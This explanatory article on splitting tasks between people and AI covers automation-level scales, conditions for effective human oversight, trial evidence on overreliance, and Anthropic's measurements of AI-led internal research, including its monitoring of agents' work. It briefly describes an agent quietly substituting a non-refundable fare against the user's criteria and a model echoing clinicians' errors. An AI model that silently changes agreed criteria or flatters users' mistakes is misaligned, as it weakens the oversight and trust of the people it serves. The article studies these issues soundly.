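# Dividing work between people and AI: handing tasks over while keeping oversight

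## What is divided when a person and an AI share a task?

Human–AI task sharing is the division of work between a person and an AI system. Engineers have studied how to split work between people and machines since the mid-twentieth century, first for air traffic control and later for undersea robots, cockpits and power plants. Most of those machines did one kind of job, whereas a language model can look things up, restate the problem, propose answers, carry out steps and comment on the result, all in one conversation. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, sees this combination as what sets generative AI apart from earlier tools. A person can now consider handing over almost any part of a task.

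People use three main arrangements, or fixed ways of dividing planning, deciding, executing and fixing between a person and an AI. In the first, the AI suggests and the person decides, as when a radiologist looks at a program's marks on a scan and then makes the diagnosis. In the second, the person plans and the AI executes, as when a programmer lists the changes to a piece of software and an AI writes the code. In the third, the AI plans and the person fixes what is wrong in the plan or the finished work.

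Offloading means handing part of a task to an AI so that the person no longer does it. Oversight is a person's ability both to notice that an AI's work is wrong and to stop, change or undo it. A traveller lacks oversight if they spot the wrong date on a ticket but can't cancel it, or if they could cancel it but never check the date. An agent is an AI system that uses tools (such as a web browser, a payment form or a code editor) to carry out many steps towards a goal without an instruction for each one.

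Weiss (2026) observes in *Human-AI Collaboration*, a catalogue of ways to work with AI, that delegating a routine task frees a person for harder work but also hides how the output was produced, so the person may simply accept it. Weiss recommends taking back control now and then and reviewing at least a sample of the output. Following this advice requires knowing the field well enough to judge the sample.

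### Five parts of a task, and one business trip

Most tasks have five parts: setting the goal, planning, deciding, executing and checking. Setting the goal includes setting the criteria for success. Planning means writing down, before execution, the steps that should lead to the goal. Deciding means choosing between the options, and executing is the part that changes something in the world. Checking means comparing an AI's suggestion, plan, action or finished work with what the person wanted, and fixing whatever falls short.

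Suppose an engineer in Leeds has to see a client in Italy at nine next Tuesday and can spend up to £900. The client's head office is in Milan, but the meeting is at its plant in Turin. The calendar entry gives only the client's name.

| Part | AI suggests, person decides | Person plans, AI executes | AI plans, person corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The engineer sets it and knows the place, time and budget | The engineer sets it and writes it into the plan | The engineer sets it, often in one loose sentence |
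| Planning | The AI lists three itineraries; the engineer sees the list but not what the search left out | The engineer writes the steps: Monday flight to Turin, refundable fare, hotel near the plant | The AI writes a full itinerary; the engineer sees its assumptions only if the AI states them |
| Deciding | The engineer picks one; stopping an error is still free | The engineer has made the large choices; the agent makes the small ones, mostly unseen | The AI chooses and the engineer amends; this is the last free moment to stop an error |
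| Executing | The engineer books and can stop at every screen before payment | The agent books; the engineer sees a request for approval, or nothing until the confirmation | The agent books the corrected plan; the engineer sees what the agent reports |
| Checking and fixing | The engineer checks along the way | The engineer compares the bookings with the plan; a repair may cost a cancellation | The engineer compares the bookings with the goal; a repair may cost a cancellation |

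Suppose the AI takes the client's address from an old invoice and wrongly concludes that the client is in Milan. If the AI suggests flights and the engineer decides, the engineer sees three Milan flights and has two easy chances to notice the mistake, first when reading the list and again when typing the city into the booking form. If the engineer plans the trip and the agent books it, this mistake is unlikely because the engineer has specified Turin. But the agent might buy a non-refundable fare because the refundable one has sold out, or book the right hotel for the wrong week. Whether the engineer can stop such mistakes in time depends largely on whether the agent is set to send a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. Without a prompt, the engineer first learns of the mistake from the confirmation e-mail.

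When the AI plans the trip, "Milan" appears at the top of a tidy itinerary, above a dozen correct details, and the engineer has to catch an assumption that wasn't their own. Until the agent books, the engineer can correct it with one sentence. After that, the change costs whatever the fare rules require, and by nine on Tuesday, when the engineer is in the wrong city, it is too late to fix.

### Why handing over execution is different

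Letting an AI make the bookings is different from letting it decide what counts as a good trip, though both are called "using AI". Ru distinguishes execution locus (who performs an operation) from cognitive governance (who sets the goals and criteria, chooses the next step, decides when to stop and makes the final judgement).

A person can leave all the searching, drafting and calculating to an AI and still determine the question, the standard of evidence and the conclusion. A person can also do most of the work by hand but leave those decisions to the AI. For example, an engineer who personally books every leg of a trip from a list that the AI has ranked by price has let the AI decide that price is what matters.

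The difference affects whether anyone can catch an error. When the engineer hands over only execution, they still have their own criteria (Turin, refundable, under £900) and can check any booking against them. If the AI also set the criteria, its booking will tend to meet them, and the engineer has no independent standard to check it against. If the engineer hands over the final judgement, they no longer check the booking at all.

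Deciding what a task is for and carrying it out overlap, because carrying it out always involves small choices. Ru distinguishes local control over an operation from control over what the activity is for, but small choices add up. An agent that finds a refundable fare sold out and books a non-refundable one has changed a criterion while appearing only to carry out the plan.

Measuring how much someone uses AI does not reveal any of this. In Ru's example, two people each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument. After a serious error, a person may use AI as much as before but check the sources and make an independent comparison before accepting anything. Ru's framework is theoretical and offers propositions for others to test, so it supports the distinction but does not measure how often people lose control of the work without noticing.

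### Scales for placing a division of work

The oldest scale is really a list of what people and machines each do better. It appeared in 1951 in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing, calculating and doing many things at once.

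A designer following Fitts would have the machine compare the four hundred fares and leave the engineer to judge whether the visit is worth making. Two of the arrangements keep to that split, the one where the AI suggests and the one where the person plans. An AI that plans takes over improvisation and judgement, which Fitts assigned to people. Language models now do a good deal of the work he assigned to people, so a division based on who is better at what needs redrawing with every new model.

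In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, ranked by how much say the person keeps, from nearly all of it to none.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has worked out completely | Person plans, AI executes |
| 2 | Works out the options | AI suggests, person decides |
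| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | AI suggests, person decides |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not perform | AI suggests, person decides |
| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the person approves | AI plans, person corrects the plan |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the person time to stop it | AI plans, person corrects the plan |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it afterwards | AI does the work, person repairs it |
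| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only when the person asks | None of the three |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it selects the matter for reporting | None of the three |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | None of the three |

These placements are approximate because one task can span several levels. An engineer who writes a complete plan and hands it to an agent is at level 1 for the plan. If the agent then chooses a fare that the plan didn't specify, and the engineer learns about it from the confirmation, that choice is at level 7, even though both happen within the same ten minutes. From level 8 upwards, a person no longer reliably hears what the computer did, so oversight depends on someone thinking to ask the right question.

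*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. An AI that only suggests scores high on the first two stages, in the middle on selection and zero on implementation. When the person plans, selection is mostly human and implementation almost wholly automatic. An AI that plans scores high on the first three stages, and on the fourth as well if it also makes the bookings. They wanted designers to judge any such profile first by its effect on the human operator (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, skill) and then by the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong outcome would cause. For decisions with grave consequences, they advised against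 high automation of the selection stage. The model has no separate stage for choosing the goal or repairing the result, so it leaves out part of what a person and an AI divide.

K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. A consultant answers the agent's questions about preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky. An observer watches and can only switch it off. The engineer who picks from suggestions is an operator. The engineer who corrects an itinerary is a consultant, or an approver if only approval remains. The engineer who writes the whole plan starts as an operator and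 may become an observer once the agent starts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every purchase.

Weiss adds initiative, meaning whether the AI waits for input or acts on its own. Only the tenth of the older levels touches on this. An agent that notices the calendar entry and starts looking for flights unasked has started setting goals, even if it then asks for approval.

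### The objection that the work itself changes

Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized the whole practice of dividing tasks in this way in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that such lists assume substitution, meaning that a machine can take over one part of a person's work without changing the rest. In their view, automation transforms what people do and creates new kinds of work and new ways to fail.

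In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, which Ru summarises, knowledge workers using generative AI reported that their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to integrating the AI's answers, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. These are self-reports, but they match the trip example. The engineer used to compare flights and now writes instructions, reads itineraries and deals with exceptions. Reading itineraries and dealing with exceptions require knowledge of fares that the engineer gained by comparing flights. Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument in 1983, that automation removes the practice people need to intervene well. People who only watch a process also tend to step in late or wrongly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

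The objection is strong against Fitts's list but weaker against a division that counts checking and fixing as work in its own right. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves accepted that automation changes human activity, often in ways its designers did not intend. A scale can show who does what, but it cannot predict how well the person will do the part that remains. Listing someone as "approver" on a chart therefore does not establish that errors will be caught.

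### What makes oversight meaningful

Having a person somewhere in the process is not enough for oversight to work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024).

The overseer needs sufficient causal power over the system and its effects. For the engineer, that means a working cancel button, available early enough to matter. The overseer also needs suitable access to the relevant facts, both those on the screen (the city, the fare conditions) and those the person already knows (the meeting is in Turin). The third condition is self-control. Someone who is exhausted, or who has four minutes for forty approvals, may have the button and the facts but still not be in control of their own decision. Finally, the overseer needs intentions that fit the role. An employee who just wants to get rid of the request,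 or whom a company has appointed mainly to take the blame, will approve the Milan flight even if every other condition is met.

The three arrangements make different conditions harder to meet. When an AI only suggests, the person keeps their power, since nothing happens until they act, but they see only the facts the AI selected. A person who writes the plan fully knows its criteria but has less power once the agent is running. A person correcting an AI's plan has power until execution begins but may lack the facts, because the plan's text doesn't include the reasons for each step. In any arrangement, approving a long run of steps weakens the person's self-control.

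All four conditions can be met to varying degrees. Meeting them makes it possible for a person to catch errors, but doesn't determine what share they will catch. Experiments are needed to measure that share, called the detection rate.

### How people and AI divide work now

Records from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give the most detailed view of how people and AI currently divide work. In its January 2026 Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic classed just over half of the conversations on its chat service as augmentation, in which the user learns, works through a task in rounds or asks for feedback. Automated use made up most of the traffic sent to the models by customers' own programs.

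People who work with coding agents typically make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to the AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people held with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.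 These shares count every decision equally, although one choice of approach can matter more than fifty file edits.

Inside Anthropic, the division has shifted further toward AI. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index builds on a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which had rated over sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 for automation. The index has six levels, AL0 to AL5. AI has no involvement at AL0, collaborates at AL3, leads at AL4 and works with full autonomy at AL5.

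According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic filled in the index using about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. By August, AI led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

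"AI leads" has a fairly definite meaning. The business journalist 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, relays Anthropic's example of a data pipeline that breaks overnight. An engineer passes the report to Claude and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, deals with any new faults that appear, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. Of the five parts of the task, the engineer keeps the goal, the check and the final decision.

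Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic worries about AI gradually taking over the more consequential choices, such as the direction of research. AL4, as 吕 describes it, stops short of that. According to 吕, OpenAI's automated research has the same limit, as deciding what to do remains the weakest link and tasks of more than four hours need frequent human intervention. At Anthropic, machines already do most of the checking. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

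The 26% figure calls for some caution because Claude models graded the work of Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that the line between AI collaborating and AI leading is partly subjective. Roughly two-thirds of the work is rated AL3, just below that line, so a slightly more generous grader would produce a much higher figure, and a stricter one would produce a lower figure. The direction of change since February is probably more reliable than the figure itself. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor these measurements.

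## When an AI suggests and a person decides, are the decisions better?

When an AI suggests and a person decides, the decisions are usually better than the person's alone, but usually no better than the AI's alone. To see why, suppose an AI and a person each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI gets 80 right and the person 70. Their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong on a case the AI gets wrong than on any other.

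| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 |

The person and the AI disagree on 38 cases (24 + 14). If the person keeps every answer on which they agree, 56 of those answers are right. The AI alone gets 80 right, so the person beats it only by choosing correctly in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements. Siding with the AI every time gets 24 right. Tossing a coin gets 19 right on average, for a total of 75, which is between the person's 70 and the AI's 80. Perfect choices would bring the total to 94. The other six cases stay wrong because both gave the same wrong answer, so no disagreement prompts the person to check.

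It is generous to assume that the errors are independent. If the same cases are hard for both the person and the AI, and both are wrong on 12 cases instead of 6, they disagree on only 26. The person then has to choose correctly in more than 18 of those, and even perfect choices bring the total to only 88 correct decisions.

Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They also use a lower bar, augmentation, which requires only that the pair do better than the person alone.

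### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = +0.64) but slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these results are almost entirely about that arrangement.

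The results depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combinations scored 0.27 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 higher, though that estimate rests on 34 effect sizes and the true difference could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can take over. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

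Who was better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two of the pooled experiments, both by Cabrera and colleagues, show the contrast well because they used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

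The opening arithmetic also applies to the hotel reviews. If their errors were independent, the person and the AI would disagree on about 48 reviews in 100. A score of 69% would then mean that people chose the right answer in about 29 of those, but they needed 33 to match the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize a likely reason, which is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. People who struggle to spot fake reviews would therefore also struggle to tell when the AI has misjudged one.

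The comparison is a little harsh because it picks the better party after the results are in. A hospital or a bank choosing between a person, an AI and a combination often doesn't know in advance which is better. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Michelle Vaccaro recommends randomized tests of all three, because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. The comparison's results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single workplace.

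Most of the systems in that analysis were older classifiers. The same team has since repeated it for generative AI only in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. They did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, slightly more than in the earlier analysis. The 0.35 figure comes from the 171 effect sizes for which experimenters had also tested the AI alone, and the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, both analyses found the same pattern in sets of papers that barely overlap, which makes it hard to attribute to outdated technology.

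### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each case, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. People can hardly learn when to trust an AI under those conditions.

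Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the two together had an effect of +0.12 in studies with feedback and −0.17 in studies without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger among studies that showed people the AI's explanations, with a gain of 0.30 when there was feedback and a loss of 0.31 when there was none. Berger and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn which ones to believe.

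The evidence is correlational, as the meta-analysis states. No study in the 74 papers gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gain of 0.30 rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

More direct evidence suggests that feedback helps people who already know something about the question much more than people who rely on the AI because they don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful language model still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. Persuasion fell to 21%, no longer significantly above chance, only among participants who were very confident and received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful. Without feedback, models changed the minds of confident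 participants 44% of the time.

Feedback is also often scarce in real work. A radiologist who misses a small tumour may not find out for two years, if ever, and a manager who rejects a good job applicant has no way to find out.

### Trials with language models

Researchers have tested this most often on doctors. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, and the other half had only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

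One explanation was that the physicians had little experience prompting the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from either group, so the new design had closed the gap between clinicians and the AI but had not made the clinicians better than the AI.

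A newer trial had a similar result. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% but did not exceed the model's. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so part of the rise may come from taking a second look.

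Two other experiments did find synergy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that got 60% right. Those who read the model's explanations scored 72.5%. They accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. The model was wrong often enough that these corrections outnumbered the right answers they rejected. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, which scored 71%. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

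Both models made many errors that people could correct. If an AI is right on 95 cases in 100, the person who is right on 70 has less to add. With independent errors, they disagree on 32 cases, and the AI is right in 28.5 of them. To be more accurate than the AI, the person has to choose correctly in more than 89% of the disagreements, compared with 63% in the opening example. Each improvement in the AI raises that percentage, even though the person is no less accurate than before.

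### Why people choose wrongly when they disagree with the AI

People go wrong in both directions. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, sometimes within the same hour.

The first answer a person sees acts as an anchor, and later judgements stay close to it. Anchoring feeds automation bias, the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants. This leads to overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when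 it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the results measure how far people defer to something labelled AI and are weak evidence about any product on the market.

Fact-checkers in one experiment made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed the economist Alex Moehring about the experiment, in which an AI gave fact-checkers the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a probability of 95%, and in such cases they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Moehring said the main cause was overconfidence, because the fact-checkers treated their own information as more accurate than it was.

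The most detailed account of how people combine an AI's opinion with their own comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. They showed the X-rays alone, with the AI's probability for each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI's probabilities were based only on the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so they judged correctness against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

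By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet showing radiologists the AI's probabilities brought no average improvement, even though they moved their own estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The advice helped when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, but this was cancelled out by the harm it did when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the patient's clinical history cut the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they did have useful information that the AI lacked.

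To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each radiologist's final estimate:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner would set both weights, b and d, to 1 and count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting model, the weight on the AI was 0.26 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also double-counted evidence. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account much of what the AI reports, but radiologists treated it as independent evidence.

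Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% probability of disease. The AI, going by the same shadow, also gives 30%. It has added no new information, so the right estimate is still 30%. A radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence would count the shadow twice and arrive at 62%. The weights from the experiment give an estimate of about 40%, which is still too high. In the experiment itself, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

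This finding complicates the usual advice to trust the AI more or to trust it less. On its own, underweighting the AI reduces the benefit but never makes a decision worse than it would have been without AI. Double-counting can make it worse, and getting radiologists to give the AI more weight without teaching them which information it has already used would increase the double-counting. The experiment used an image classifier from 2019, and no one has fitted the same formula to people talking with a language model, where the evidence is a paragraph of argument with no single probability. Within the experiment, the best policy was to give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, depending on what checking costs.

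### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help, though seeing the AI's reasons should let a person spot the bad ones. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference to synergy. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone.

Whether an explanation helps depends largely on whether it makes the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This may be why explanations worked on the LSAT, where a reader can follow an argument and find the gap. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the AI's answer but not whether the answer was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites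 a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not correct this.

The dermatology trial suggests that citations can backfire, even though they look easier to check than coloured patches. Citations are meant to help physicians accept correct advice, and when the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it and 34% of the time if they thought none did. But when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer only 34.8% of the time if they thought a source supported the model's answer, compared with 92% if they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues think that a source about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing any. The 34.8% figure comes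 from just 23 decisions, and the trial did not assign good and bad citations at random, so its exact size is uncertain.

Showing people the AI's confidence has helped less. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the model's probabilities scored 47%, about the same as those who saw only its answers (48.5%) and well below the 60% the model scored alone. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier research that found people rely on a language model's answers less often when it expresses doubt in the first person. But relying on the model less improves decisions only if people reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

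### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make people think before the AI's suggestion can anchor them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, known as cognitive forcing. Participants gave their own answer first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

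When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so even with forcing, people did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion.

Overall accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have done nearly as much harm when the AI was right, presumably because people who had committed to an answer also resisted good advice. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking got a significant benefit on the full task. The three designs did not differ significantly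 from one another, so the experiment supports forcing in general but not answering first in particular.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also reports a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The review *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing increased automation bias. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's opinion gave clinicians no advantage, and those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

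That trial also revealed a problem that older systems such as image classifiers didn't have. The clinician's opinion could influence the language model's, so the second opinion partly repeated the first. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its list still included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first.

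In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival and then discussed the ranking with an AI assistant, which tended to repeat their mistakes. Training people to write prompts that discouraged this reduced the direct copying, but errors in their rankings still carried over into the assistant's advice. It is probably safer for people to write down their first answer where the assistant can't read it.

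### Which errors get corrected

AI advice corrects people's errors fairly well, though the rate varies. In the dermatology trial, physicians fixed 110 of their 215 wrong answers after seeing the model's answers, and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) fixed between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, leaving more than half uncorrected.

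Oversight depends on the person correcting the AI's errors, and the evidence that people do this well is weaker. In the dermatology trial, physicians accepted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where only the model was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where only they were right. Someone with those rates in the opening example would choose correctly in about 24.5 of the 38 disagreements, which is no better than the AI working alone, even though the person has spent time on all 100 cases.

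People often make decisions worse when they override an AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one. Random overrides would have added three errors for each one removed, so the participants did only somewhat better than chance. How the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. A warning that makes people more sceptical can therefore help them catch more of the AI's errors and still leave them with fewer correct decisions overall.

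That trade may be worth making where the AI's errors do much more harm than the person's. It works only if the person can reach a sound answer without the AI, an ability that doctors may lose if they stop practising it. It doesn't correct the six cases in the opening example that both get wrong, because the person sees that the AI's answer matches their own and has no reason to look again.

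## When a person plans and an AI executes, does the result match the plan?

When a person plans and an AI executes, the result usually matches the written plan. Much of what goes wrong comes from details the person left out. Planning first has a clear advantage over choosing from an AI's suggestions because the person decides what they want before an AI's answer can anchor them.

The person first writes the steps, the limits and a test of success. For the trip to Turin, the limits are to spend no more than £900 and book only refundable fares, and the test is whether the engineer can be at the plant by nine on Tuesday. The agent turns each step into actions, so "book a flight" becomes a search, a comparison of fares, a form and a payment. The engineer then compares the confirmations with the plan, line by line.

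### Calling plays

Engineers designed a version of this arrangement for military drones long before language models could interpret a plan. In *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described a delegation interface modelled on a sports team's playbook. The operator calls a named play, adding as much or as little detail as they like, and a planning program that has the same breakdown of the task fills in the rest.

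Miller's *Delegation Architectures* follows an operator through one mission. The operator picks "Airfield Denial" from a list of three plays. The program already has the outline (fly in, attack, fly out), and the operator supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and let the program choose the aircraft and routes, or open the fly-in step and choose the formation and altitude. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the targets are too far away for the fuel on board, the program has to report that it can't make a plan.

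Miller lists five kinds of instruction, each with its own duty for whoever receives it. The trip examples here are added.

| What the person gives | For the Turin trip | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Be at the plant by nine on Tuesday | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Fly on Monday, sleep near the plant, take a taxi | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
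| Things to avoid | Non-refundable fares | Avoid them, or report that it can't |
| Things to include | A hotel with a desk | Include them, or report that it can't |
| A policy | Punctuality matters more than price | Weigh its choices accordingly |

The first two rows can conflict. If a strike grounds Monday's flights, an agent given the goal should look for a train, while one given the plan should stop and report. People instructing a language model often don't say which of the two they are giving, so the agent has to guess.

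Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested the idea two years before the 2007 paper, in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005). They had people command up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. In the first experiment, people won more often and faster with the delegation interface when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces. The flexible ones worked better with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight robots, perhaps because people had too little attention left to choose how to command each one.

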